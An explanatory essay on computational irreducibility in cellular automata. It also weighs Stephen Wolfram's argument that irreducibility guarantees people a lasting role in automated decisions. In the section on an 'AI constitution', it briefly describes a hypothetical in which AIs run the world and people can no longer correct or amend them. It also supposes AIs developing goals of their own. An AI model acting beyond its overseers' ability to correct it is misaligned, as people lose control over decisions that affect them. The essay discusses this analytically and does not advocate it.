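# Does computational irreducibility guarantee people a lasting role in automated decisions?

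## What computational irreducibility means

A process is computationally irreducible when no method finds its outcome with substantially less work than running the process step by step. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s, after noticing that there seemed to be no quick way to calculate what some systems would do, even when their rules were very short and fully explicit. He has since concluded from it that machines will always leave people choices to make. Judging that conclusion requires a fairly exact understanding of irreducibility, which people easily confuse with randomness, chaos or the undecidable problems of mathematical logic.

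### Two rules run by hand

In a deterministic process, the present state and a fixed rule allow exactly one next state. Elementary cellular automata are among the simplest examples. Each consists of a row of cells, coloured black (1) or white (0), and a rule that determines a cell's next colour from its own present colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. All the cells change at once. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255.

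Rule 90 turns a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Rule 30 is slightly more complicated. If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. The first four steps from a single black cell are as follows.

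| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

At step 1 of Rule 30, the centre cell and both its neighbours are black. The centre cell turns white at step 2 because its left neighbour is black and the cell and its right neighbour are not both white.

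A shortcut is a method that gives a process's later state with much less computation than the process itself takes, and Rule 90 has one. Each new cell in Rule 90 records whether the sum of its two neighbours is odd or even. Each entry in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so the black cells of Rule 90 are exactly where Pascal's triangle has odd numbers. After n steps, the cell at offset 2m − n from the starting cell (negative offsets lie to the left) is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n, m) is odd. We can check this without calculating the coefficient, because C(n, m) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of m is in a place where n also has a 1. For n = 6 (binary 110) and m = 2 (binary 010), n has a 1 in the same place as m, so C(6, 2) = 15 is odd and the cell two places left of the start is black at step 6. For m = 1 (binary 001), n has a 0 in that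 place, so C(6, 1) = 6 is even and the cell four places left is white. At step one million, the test compares twenty binary digits, while a direct run takes about a trillion cell updates.

Several other rules allow similar shortcuts. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) gives one for Rule 150. In the column next to the centre, the colour at step n depends only on whether n written in binary ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through Rule 102, which adds each cell to its right neighbour and records only whether the sum is odd. After two steps the middle cell has been added twice and cancels out, and by repeated doubling the same cancellation occurs at every power of two. After 1,024 steps a cell depends only on the sum of two starting cells, its own and the one 1,024 places to the right, so one addition replaces 524,800 cell updates, whatever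 the starting row.

Nobody has published anything comparable for Rule 30. Wolfram offers prizes totalling $30,000 for answers to three questions about its centre column of black and white cells. The third is whether finding the nth cell always takes an effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram is confident that known regularities in the pattern could reduce this a little, but he has tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column without success.

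Rule 30's formula differs only slightly from those of the easy rules. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 gives the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by two. Without the product qr, it would be Rule 150, for which a complete algebraic theory exists. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, describes the same feature as a latch. Rule 30 contains an OR, and once one input of an OR is 1, the other input makes no difference. In Rule 90, the sums respond to every change in either input, so one can work out the effect of each starting cell separately and add the effects.

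Condrey proves that no column of a Rule 30 pattern settles permanently on one colour if the pattern starts from a finite, non-zero number of black cells. Whether a column can settle into a longer repeating cycle is still open, and so is the first of Wolfram's prize questions, whether the centre column ever becomes periodic. Another 2026 result concerns digit tricks like the one for Rule 150. According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), any finite-state machine that produced the centre column by reading the binary digits of n, lowest digit first, would need at least 8,191 internal states. This excludes only small machines of this kind, and whether any shortcut exists remains open. "No known shortcut" therefore means that people had found none by September 2026. The statement could soon be out of date, because AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing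 open problems in mathematics since that month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

### Randomness, chaos and undecidability

Rule 30's output looks random, but a random process has no rule that determines its next state. Rule 30 does, so everyone who runs it from the same start gets the same cells. Among the first billion cells of the centre column, Wolfram counts 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, and for many years his company's software drew its random numbers from Rule 30. A gambler betting on these cells would do no better than against a fair coin unless they knew the source, in which case they could win every bet by running the rule.

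A computationally irreducible sequence can still have a short description. "Rule 30, one black cell, a billion steps" fits on one line and completely describes a billion cells, but producing the cells from that description takes a long computation.

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows until it swamps the forecast. The standard example is the map that repeatedly takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Write the starting value as sin²θ. Since sin²(2θ) = 4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ), each step doubles the angle, and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The system is chaotic because any error in the angle doubles too, so an error of one part in a billion grows as large as the starting angle after about thirty steps. But anyone who knows θ to enough digits can still use the formula to jump straight to step n. As Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science*,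 sensitivity to the starting state does not by itself prevent a system from having a formula. When Rule 30 starts from one black cell, the starting state is known exactly, but nobody can jump ahead to a later step.

Undecidability concerns questions about unlimited running time. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a checking program could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is "yes", the second program loops forever, and if the answer is "no", it stops. When the second program is given its own text, it therefore stops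 exactly when the checker answers that it won't. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

The paradox goes away when the question has a time limit, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Irreducibility is about how much computation it takes to answer such bounded questions. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, pointed out that simulating a cellular automaton shows whether a pattern has died out by a given step, but that no general upper bound exists on the time needed to learn its ultimate fate. A finite row does have a bound, because a row of N two-coloured cells has only 2ᴺ states and must start repeating itself within 2ᴺ steps. But for a hundred cells 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰, so a question can be decidable and still take far too much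 computation to answer in practice.

Irreducibility is also about the amount of computation required, not how long it takes. A fast computer can run Rule 30 ahead of a slow one and show what the slow one will produce, without using a shortcut.

### Where the idea came from, and the conjecture behind it

Doubts about prediction are much older than computers. Isaac Newton wrote in 1684 that, unless he was mistaken, no human mind could find exact and easily calculated laws for the motions of many planets acting on one another. For the next three centuries, scientists mostly blamed such difficulties on a lack of cleverness, poor measurements or rough approximations. Wolfram began running cellular automata in the early 1980s and, by his own account, had formulated computational irreducibility by 1984. In his 1985 paper, he suggested that processes with shortcuts may be the exception in physics.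 He gave the idea its best-known form in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, where he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through.

In the book, Wolfram also gives his reason for expecting irreducibility nearly everywhere, a conjecture he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it happens in a laptop or a weather system. According to the Principle, almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication, and this shared level is the highest there is.

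Wolfram's main clue is universality. A universal system can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting state. Ordinary computers are universal, and so is the elementary cellular automaton Rule 110, which is surprising because its rule table has only eight entries. Wolfram then argues from the Principle to irreducibility. To reach an outcome in fewer steps than a system takes, a predictor has to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. If almost all systems already compute at the same highest level of sophistication, no predictor has that advantage, and practically all behaviour that is neither repetitive nor nested (built, like Rule 90's, from smaller copies of itself) must be irreducible.

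This argument has gaps. Nobody has proved the Principle, and its key phrase, "obviously simple", has no exact test. Wolfram allows that some aspect of the Principle could turn out to be invalid. Universality also guarantees only that, for any computation, some starting state will produce it. As Wolfram says in the prize announcement, it does not settle what happens from a given starting state or how long a given result takes to compute. For example, Rule 110 started from an entirely white row stays white forever, which is trivial to predict. The Principle is therefore not enough to show that a specific process is irreducible without evidence about that process.

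### Pockets of reducibility

Even if Rule 30 is irreducible as a whole, parts of it are easy to predict. In the table, the second cell from the right-hand end of the black pattern is black at step 1, white at step 2, black at step 3 and white at step 4. It will alternate forever because the end cell is always black, so the OR in the rule always gives 1, which flips the colour at every step. The cell will therefore be white at step one million, since that is an even number.

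Wolfram calls a feature like this, which a shortcut can predict inside an irreducible process, a pocket of reducibility. He finds a much bigger one on the left side of Rule 30, where the diagonals become periodic. Over the first 100,000 steps, the border between this orderly region and the disorder beside it drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per step. The pattern's left edge moves a full cell per step, so the orderly region covers roughly three-quarters of the left half.

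Pockets of reducibility differ in how much computation they take to use. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) shows how to look up a distant cell on any fixed diagonal in a number of operations that grows only with the number of digits in n, given a suitable description of that diagonal. That count excludes the work of obtaining the description, and by one measure the descriptions grow from 105 terms for diagonal 20 to 64,939 for diagonal 44. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so a fast lookup for each diagonal does not give a fast lookup for the column.

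Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, claims that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility. He argues that science has succeeded because scientists have concentrated on the features that can be calculated. The claim is hard to test, and it does not guarantee that a pocket will cover the feature someone needs. It does mean that a system's irreducibility does not imply that nobody can predict anything useful about it.

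### Decisions made by machines

In automated decision-making, a machine selects and carries out actions without a person choosing each time. A decision point is a moment when the machine must take one of several actions. A traffic light controller reaches one every few seconds, when it either keeps the light green or changes it.

Settling a decision point means selecting an action by a stated standard, which does not require predicting every consequence. A traffic light controller can apply the standard "give the green to the longest queue" by counting waiting cars, even if the movement of traffic across the whole city is irreducible. Applying the standard "choose whatever makes the city's total delay smallest over the next hour" exactly would require a forecast of that movement. The longest-queue standard may well be the worse of the two, but it always gives the controller an action to take.

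## The argument that people will always have choices to make

Wolfram's case for a lasting human role starts from the claim that machines carry out goals, and that those goals have to come from somewhere. A traffic light that gives the green to the longest queue, for example, follows a standard that somebody picked. Wolfram has returned to this theme repeatedly since 2016, but irreducibility had almost no part in the early version.

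### From goals to irreducibility

*AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), a conversation with Wolfram on the website Edge, contains the early version of this argument. He divides work into inventing goals and executing them. People have been automating execution for thousands of years, and he expects machines to become very good at it, in intellectual work as well as in moving things around. He says that inventing the goal does not have a path to automation in the same sense.

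Wolfram bases this argument on the Principle of Computational Equivalence. If brains and weather systems perform equally sophisticated computations, intelligence cannot be what sets people apart. What remains is their particular biology, psychology and cultural history, which Wolfram thinks give rise to human purposes. A box on a desk that thought as well as any brain would still lack them. He also doubts that purpose means anything without some history. He points out that a person from a thousand years ago would find it crazy to spend an hour walking on a treadmill, because the reasons for doing so belong to our time.

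Near the end of the conversation, Wolfram uses irreducibility to explain why he thinks human history means something. No shortcut leads to its outcome, so people have to go through the steps. He doesn't use irreducibility to argue that machines will keep needing people. He expects people to follow the suggestions of AIs most of the time, because the advice will probably be better than what they would have worked out for themselves. He followed an early GPS in the same way, and it once directed him onto a pier in Boston Harbor.

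Seven years later, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Wolfram gave irreducibility a much larger role in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He still traces goals to human history, but he adds that the world will keep producing situations in which someone has to apply them. He thinks people could not one day decide they have done enough and let everything run automatically, because the world will not stay as they arranged it. He seems to stand by the essay, since his publishing company announced an ebook for summer 2026 with the same title and the same eleven section headings.

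By September 2026, people were telling Wolfram that mathematicians might as well leave research to AIs, which kept solving open problems. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), he compares this with the reception of Mathematica, the software his company introduced in 1988. Mathematica essentially took over symbolic integration, and in his view this raised the level of mathematics that people could do. He thinks modern AI does more than that. A mathematician tends to have read hundreds of papers, while an AI has effectively read millions, so it can easily try many combinations and sometimes connect results in surprising ways. He says the core of pure mathematics is the human imagination that guides which questions to ask. This is the same division between goals and execution as in 2016, but machines now do far more of the work.

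An earlier form of the idea appears in *Invention versus discovery in mathematics*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram concludes there that the basic directions of present-day mathematics are mostly inventions, meaning that people created them somewhat arbitrarily. If he is right, no calculation can show which direction mathematics ought to take next. But a machine can make an arbitrary choice too, so the note is better evidence that there is no right answer than that a person has to choose.

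The 2016 argument could be sound even if people set a few goals once and never had to set any again. Only the 2023 essay gives a reason to expect they will have to keep choosing.

### The six premises

Wolfram's essay moves between jobs, biology, economics and ethics, and he doesn't set the argument out as a proof. Put in order, its claims are these:

1. Nature, society and AI systems develop in computationally irreducible ways.
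2. So no finite amount of automation covers everything that will happen.
3. Anyone who wants to preserve anything must therefore, at some point, go beyond the existing automation.
4. There are then unlimited paths to take, and no derivable right answer about which to take.
5. The choice must come from outside the automated system.
6. It comes from people, through their biological and cultural history.

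Premises 1 to 3 form the argument from surprise, the claim that irreducibility keeps producing situations that existing automation does not cover. Premises 4 to 6 form the argument from choice, the claim that in such situations there are many paths and no right answer can be derived, so someone must choose. Someone could accept either argument without the other. An engineer might expect endless surprises but think a machine could calculate the best response to each. A philosopher might think that people must choose their own values even if nothing surprising ever happened.

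### The argument from surprise

Wolfram describes people trying to make the world predictably comfortable for themselves. But nature and society keep changing irreducibly, so something eventually happens that their automation does not cover. In his example of computer security, linking computers and people in one automated network gives people the new job of defending it, even though it might seem to leave them nothing more to do. He also predicted new occupations such as prompt engineering, and he cites US census records going back to 1850 as support, but only employment data can show whether such work appears and lasts.

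For premise 1, Wolfram relies on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which nobody has proved. He also makes a remark about AI that is hard to reconcile with the premise. He says that in most neural networks the input passes through once to produce the output, and that a computation this shallow cannot be irreducible. He suspects that ChatGPT could in principle perform any computation because it feeds its own text back in, but he thinks nearly all of what it does in practice is shallow. Newer systems write long intermediate reasoning and run programs, so the remark applies less well to them. A shallow system can also encounter surprises in an irreducible environment. Still, by Wolfram's account, an AI system is not necessarily irreducible.

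In premise 2, "covers" has to mean more than "has an action for", because the longest-queue controller has an action for every possible arrangement of cars, including those its designers never imagined. Wolfram needs the stronger claim that some of the controller's actions will lead to results people don't want.

The premise that every finite automation fails to cover some situation also does not imply that there is a situation no automation can cover. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number. A new machine might therefore deal with each surprise soon after it appears. Wolfram describes a cycle of this kind, in which the spread of telephones created work for switchboard operators, automatic switching ended that work, and the growth of telecommunications then created other jobs.

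A defender could reply that a machine that keeps extending itself is still a finite automation, so it must eventually meet something it does not cover. This is a good reply if premise 2 is true, but the defender would still have to show that people could cope where the machine could not. On Wolfram's account, people are computing systems too, and in *Can AI Solve Science?* he says that irreducibility limits what both people and AIs can predict.

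Premise 3 depends on what people want to preserve. Wolfram accepts that they might at first ignore whatever the automation has missed, but asserts that "in time computational irreducibility will affect everything", so anyone who cares about anything, including not going extinct, will eventually have to act. He gives no argument for "everything", and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that every irreducible process contains infinitely many predictable features. Near the right-hand edge of Rule 30, one cell alternates between black and white forever, however disorderly the middle becomes. If what someone wants to preserve is like that cell, surprises elsewhere will never affect it. Human survival probably isn't like that, but this is a judgment about asteroids, diseases and wars, and it does not follow from irreducibility.

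### The argument from choice

Wolfram gives two reasons for premise 4, and they support different conclusions. The first is the number of paths. There are infinitely many possible programs, and no AI will ever have the resources to explore them all, so something has to select which ones to look at. But a search can be too long to finish and still have a right answer. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly, although for most positions no computer can work out which. Because the search is so long, choosers will often have to act without knowing the best path, but a best path may still exist.

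The second ground is disagreement about values. Wolfram imagines a collective choice between an option that is really good for 99% of people and really bad for 1%, and one that is pretty good for 60% and pretty bad for 40%. He says that political philosophy has no right answer for such cases. Many philosophers would dispute this, but even if he is right, irreducibility is not the reason, because a government that could foresee every effect of both options would face the same choice. The better ground for premise 4 is therefore independent of premise 1.

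Some choices also disappear as computers improve. People have to agree on which side of the road to drive on. Wolfram points out that they would not need to if every car could calculate a safe path around the others using both sides. He sees such collective decisions as partly a way to make the world simple enough for people to follow.

In support of premise 5, Wolfram says that any computational system "once 'set in motion'" just follows its rules, so its direction has to come from outside. How much this establishes depends on what counts as outside the system, since a chess program's direction might come from a programmer who died years ago or from another program that assigns it games. Wolfram also says that an AI's behaviour can go irreducibly beyond what its programmer defined, and that the same mechanism lets people have free will, in effect, while obeying deterministic laws. If people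 want to call themselves responsible for their actions on this basis, he thinks they should say the same of AIs. But an AI that is responsible for its actions in the way a person is looks like something that can choose, which premise 5 was supposed to rule out.

Premise 6 relies on irreducibility again. According to Wolfram, people will decide what to do next by drawing on all the irreducible computation that made them what they are. Nobody can calculate the outcome of that history from its beginning without going through the steps, but it is possible to use the outcome without calculating it. For example, someone who copies down the row of Rule 30 cells at step one million can continue from there without having run any of the earlier steps. Developers do something similar, though much less completely, when they train a language model on human writing. Wolfram himself attributes ChatGPT's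 usefulness to its training on text that carries detailed human history. Premise 6 therefore needs a reason to think that such copies will always leave out something that matters to the choice.

### Why an AI constitution would stay unfinished

If people could write down their goals once and for all, machines could apply them to every later decision. Wolfram considers this possibility in the form of an "AI constitution", a set of principles for AIs that run much of the world. He thinks people should write most of it in a precise computational language (his company sells one), although some definitions would have to rest on examples. A huge network of automatically executed contracts would then operate on top of it. He argues that nobody could foresee all the consequences of such a constitution or complete it by adding more rules.

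His argument about foresight applies premise 1 to the AIs. If they perform irreducible computations, the only general way to learn what they will do under a set of principles is to run them. Some results will be unexpected, and people will certainly dislike some of those.

Wolfram accepts that designers can be sure about particular features of a system if those features are reducible. But extending that certainty to everything an AI does would limit it. In a 2024 interview with Katherine Mangu-Ward, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he said that an AI that could do only what people wanted and could predict would not be able to do very much. In July 2026, his *Towards a Theory of Bugs* discussed the same trade-off in ordinary software, using reducibility and irreducibility to explain why programs do unexpected things. The trade-off will matter more to designers of a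 general-purpose AI than to designers of a traffic light, which may not need to do very much. The traffic light's designers can guarantee that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, even if nobody can predict the traffic.

The argument about adding rules uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It shows that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger set leaves another statement undecided, and so on without end. Wolfram compares ethical principles to axioms. An ethical question might have no answer that follows from the principles in a finite number of steps, and amending the principles to answer it would leave another question unanswered.

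The comparison is loose, because Gödel's theorem applies only to sets of axioms that meet his conditions, and it isn't obvious that a code of conduct for machines would have to express arithmetic. Even if it did, the theorem concerns what someone can derive from the code, and a machine can act without deriving anything. Suppose the code includes the rule "if one second of reasoning gives no answer, leave things as they are". The machine then settles every decision point, even those that involve an undecidable question. The default may sometimes be bad, but people would then object because they disliked the result, and that objection doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

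When new situations lead to unwanted results under human law, legislators pass new laws and courts set precedents. Wolfram says there would be no room for such patching in a world that AIs ran entirely by themselves. People might call some outcome a bug, but the AIs would only be following their constitution and would have no way to recognize it as one. The constitution could be allowed to evolve automatically in response to events, but he says nobody could predict whether it would evolve in the right direction. People would have to adapt to the AIs' civilization much as they adapt to nature.

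Wolfram's example weakens the case for a guaranteed role, because the people in it have every reason to correct the machines but no way to do it. A surprise gives people a reason to step in, but they can step in only if the designers provided a way to amend the rules and kept control of it.

### What a guarantee would require

Irreducibility would guarantee people a role only if it made the role necessary and permanent and ensured that people held it. A role is necessary if something that matters goes wrong without it, so work that people do because they enjoy it doesn't count. It is permanent if no later improvement in machines removes the need. People hold it only if they do the choosing themselves, rather than having shaped the machine that chooses. Wolfram concedes something on all three points, mostly in the 2023 essay.

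Wolfram concedes at the start of the essay that although there may always be more computations to do, people might not care about them, and machines might automate everything people do care about. He later replies that people's interests can grow. For example, a piece of silicon was just part of a rock until people started making microprocessors. But this example shows only that people sometimes come to care about new things, so his answer must depend on premise 3, in which the word "everything" is unsupported.

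He also limits his claim about the frontier, his word for the places where automation has run out and choices remain. He writes that people get to define what happens there "if we humans are involved". This condition makes the claim much easier to defend, since people who take part in a choice have some influence on it, but it leaves open whether they will take part. He adds a similar condition when he discusses governance, writing that people will have to come up with the principles, at least if they are in charge.

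His doubts about permanence concern the source of goals. He says that AIs that run purely on computers must get their goals from outside for now, but he expects them to develop a civilization with its own history one day. On his theory, human goals come from just such a history. He expects the AIs' activity to look more like that of natural systems, which people can describe in terms of human purposes only by treating them as human, so he doesn't conclude that AIs will have goals like ours. But this is a claim about what people will recognise. If the AIs' history can direct their behaviour, they no longer need people to direct it, whether or not people would call the result a goal.

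Wolfram's concessions about who holds the role are the most damaging. When he first says that the endless paths require a choice, he writes that "something—or someone" will have to make it. Premise 5 requires no more than that, so a machine could make the choice. He also considers building an artificial human. In his view, copying the relevant parts of a brain would not be enough, because a participant in human history also has to move around, be mortal and share other features of human life. But he would expect a successful artificial human, by definition, to have all the features of a human, which must include the ability to set goals. The barrier he describes in this passage is engineering difficulty, and irreducibility plays no part in it.

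A much less complete copy might be enough for many decisions. In the Edge conversation, Wolfram says that he cannot yet automate his replies to email, such as a request to approve a product design. But he had kept 25 years of email and 20 years of keystrokes, and he thought he should be able to train an AI on them to do what he does, perhaps better. He described a political version to Mangu-Ward in a thought experiment called "promptocracy". Everyone writes an essay about how they want the world to be, and for each decision the government asks an AI that has read all the essays what to do. In both cases the goals come from people and their history, as premise 6 requires, but no person makes the choice when a decision comes up, which a lasting role would require.

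Wolfram still expects machines to make many decisions directly, because they may be cheaper, tests may show that they get better results, or events may be too fast and too numerous for people to handle. He can imagine a time when AIs seem to do a better job of running a central bank or waging a war. Tests couldn't show what such an AI would do in every unprecedented event, but he admits that nobody can prove human leaders won't do something crazy either. He thinks people take comfort from human leaders because those leaders will feel the effects of their own mistakes. That may be a good reason to want people in charge, but it concerns trust and shared consequences, and would be just as good if the world were entirely predictable.

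Someone deciding about one automated system can assess Wolfram's argument for that system alone, without settling whether it holds for all of history. Each premise then becomes a narrower question about the system, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

| Wolfram's claim | What to find out about the system |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: the process develops irreducibly | Whether the process has a shortcut |
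| Premise 2: no finite automation covers everything | Whether the decision depends on the part of the process that nobody can predict |
| Premise 3: people must go beyond the existing automation | How often the system reaches a point where people have to step in |
| Premise 4: no derivable right answer exists | Who sets what counts as a good outcome, and whether that standard selects an action |
| Premise 5: the choice must come from outside the system | Whether a person can settle the decision point better than a machine can |
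| Premise 6: the choice comes from people | Whether people set the standard themselves or a machine infers it from their records |
| The role is permanent | Whether the need for people lasts as the automation improves |

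## How to tell whether a process has a shortcut

Finding a shortcut is enough to show that a process has one, but proving that it has none is much harder, because the proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how some theorists now study why it is so hard to prove that problems are hard. Premise 1 of Wolfram's argument, that nature, society and AI systems develop irreducibly, is therefore supported by very few proofs and many failed searches for shortcuts.

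### What a proof would have to show

Wolfram explains irreducibility through examples, and Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that *A New Kind of Science* contains no exact formalization of it. The usual wording is that the only way to learn a system's state after n steps is to run it for n steps. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, considers this too loose because it mixes a requirement about speed, that no method is faster than computing all the earlier states in turn, with a requirement about the path, that every method must pass through those states.

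Skipping a process's intermediate results doesn't always save work. The obvious way to compute n! takes about n multiplications, but they can be done in any order. For example, multiplying 2 × 4 × 6 to get 48, 3 × 5 to get 15, and then 48 × 15 gives 6! = 720 without producing 4! = 24 or 5! = 120, but it takes just as many multiplications. Computing 3¹⁶ by squaring four times in a row, starting from 3, does save work, and it also skips most of the powers in between.

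Zwirn's definition, which he first developed with Jean-Paul Delahaye, includes the path requirement. A function f is irreducible when any computation of f(n) must follow approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). For a cellular automaton, f(n) would encode row n. To make "path" exact, Zwirn uses a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that writes f(1), f(2) and the later values on its output tape in order, with a marker before each. If f is irreducible, every efficient machine for f(n) must do essentially what this machine does. "Approximately" allows for a machine that produces values close to f(1), f(2) and so on.

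Saving a constant factor does not count as a shortcut in this theory. Zwirn cites a theorem that almost any Turing machine can be replaced by a bigger one that does the same job in, say, a hundredth of the time, plus the time needed to read the input. Cutting a simulation from a day to fifteen minutes may be useful to an engineer, but the process is as irreducible as before. Zwirn also has to assume that a fastest program exists, up to a constant factor, because mathematicians have constructed artificial problems for which there is always a much faster program, so the work needed to solve them isn't a definite amount.

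Even with an exact definition, examples are scarce. One of Zwirn's candidates takes the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for each k up to n, adds these digits and returns the first digit of the sum. He says only that this function "could well be" irreducible. Krumm and Müller point out that the definition involves many choices of detail, and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it.

Someone who needs a forecast wants it before the event and doesn't care which intermediate states the calculation visited. Premise 1 therefore needs only the speed requirement, and a process that fails Zwirn's stricter definition might still be impossible to forecast in time. But looking irreducible is poor evidence that a process can't be forecast in time. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with easily predictable rules and rewrote it in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible,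 even though the shortcut still existed.

### What mathematicians have proved

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems need at least a given amount of computation. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in about n³ steps on inputs of length n but no program can solve in about n² steps.

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for slightly more than n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. If time runs out, D answers "no". Suppose a faster program Q gave the same answers as D in about n² steps. When D is given the text of Q, padded with enough blank lines for Q to finish within the limit, D gives the opposite of Q's answer. This contradicts the assumption, so no such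 Q exists. Simulating another program adds little overhead, so D needs only a little more time than its limit and fits well within n³ steps.

Seth Lloyd applied this argument to decision-making. As Krumm and Müller summarize it, any general method for determining whether a decision-maker will decide within time T, and what it will decide, must sometimes take longer than T. The proof covers machines as well as people, but it applies only to methods that work for every possible decision-maker. A particular decision-maker may still be easy to predict. For example, anyone who knows the temperature can predict what a thermostat will decide.

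The theorem depends on a problem constructed so that no fast program can solve it. To apply the theorem to a natural-looking process, one must show that the process can imitate computer programs efficiently. Rule 110 is the best-known case among the elementary cellular automata. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that it is universal, using small patterns that carry information along the row of cells and change it when they collide. His construction could take exponentially longer than the program it imitated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much more efficient one and used it to show that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

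P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input size. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is in P if t itself counts toward the input size, because a direct run takes on the order of t² cell updates. A problem in P is P-complete if a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. "Very fast" here means that the time grows only like a power of the number of digits in t, while the number of processors grows like a power of t. Most theorists believe that some problems in P have no such method, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, predicting Rule 110 has no such method either, because it is P-complete.

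P-completeness does not rule out large speedups. One processor per cell can run t steps in about t units of time, and a faster parallel method might take only the square root of t. Similarly, a single computer might need t¹·⁵ operations instead of t².

Neary and Woods's construction, combined with the time hierarchy theorem, rules out one kind of shortcut without relying on any conjecture. Rule 90 has a test whose running time grows only with the number of digits in the step number. If Rule 110 had an equally fast test that worked for every starting row, people could encode any program as a starting row and learn the result of an exponentially long run almost at once, which the theorem shows is impossible. This excludes only methods that handle all starting rows, and many individual rows are easy to predict.

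This kind of proof is hard to apply to the Rule 30 prize questions because they concern a single starting row with one black cell, which leaves no obvious place to encode a program. Besides the questions about periodicity and effort, Wolfram asks whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. All three questions appear to be open. In the first billion cells, the counts of the two colours differ by 50,076, and a billion tosses of a fair coin would give a gap at least that large about one time in nine. This is consistent with an even split but cannot prove one, because the proportions could drift later.

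Even a "yes" to the question about effort would not prove irreducibility. It would show that finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n, but running the rule directly takes on the order of n² updates. For n = 1,000,000, a method could meet that lower bound and still need only about a millionth of the computation of the direct run.

### Asking a coarser question

The results so far concern exact details, such as the colour of one cell. In physics papers of 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether they could predict less detailed features of the same automata. They used coarse-graining, which means describing a system by grouped or averaged features instead of every detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, assigned each block pattern a coarse colour, and looked for a new rule that acted only on the coarse colours. The new rule had to give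 the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then grouping the cells.

Rule 146, whose pattern looks irregular, is an example that one can check by hand. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Three neighbouring cells can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. Those five require seven black cells the step before, and those seven require nine. So after three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

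That coarse rule is Rule 128, and it has a shortcut. After a million coarse steps, a block is black only if it and the million blocks on each side all started black. The starting row is therefore enough to tell whether a given block will be completely black at step three million, without running the simulation.

Finding such groupings takes a search. Blocks of four cells have sixteen possible patterns, which can be coloured black or white in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, and each colouring must work for all 4,096 combinations of three neighbouring blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Zwirn says that Rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain, but the search covered only fairly small blocks. In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld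 argued that a coarse description is more likely to exist for larger blocks.

Rule 110 is among the 240, even though it is universal. One of its coarse descriptions labels a five-cell block black if it reads 01010 and white otherwise. No seven cells can produce 01010 one step later, which can be checked by trying to construct them from left to right. The block can therefore occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so every block is white from the first step on.

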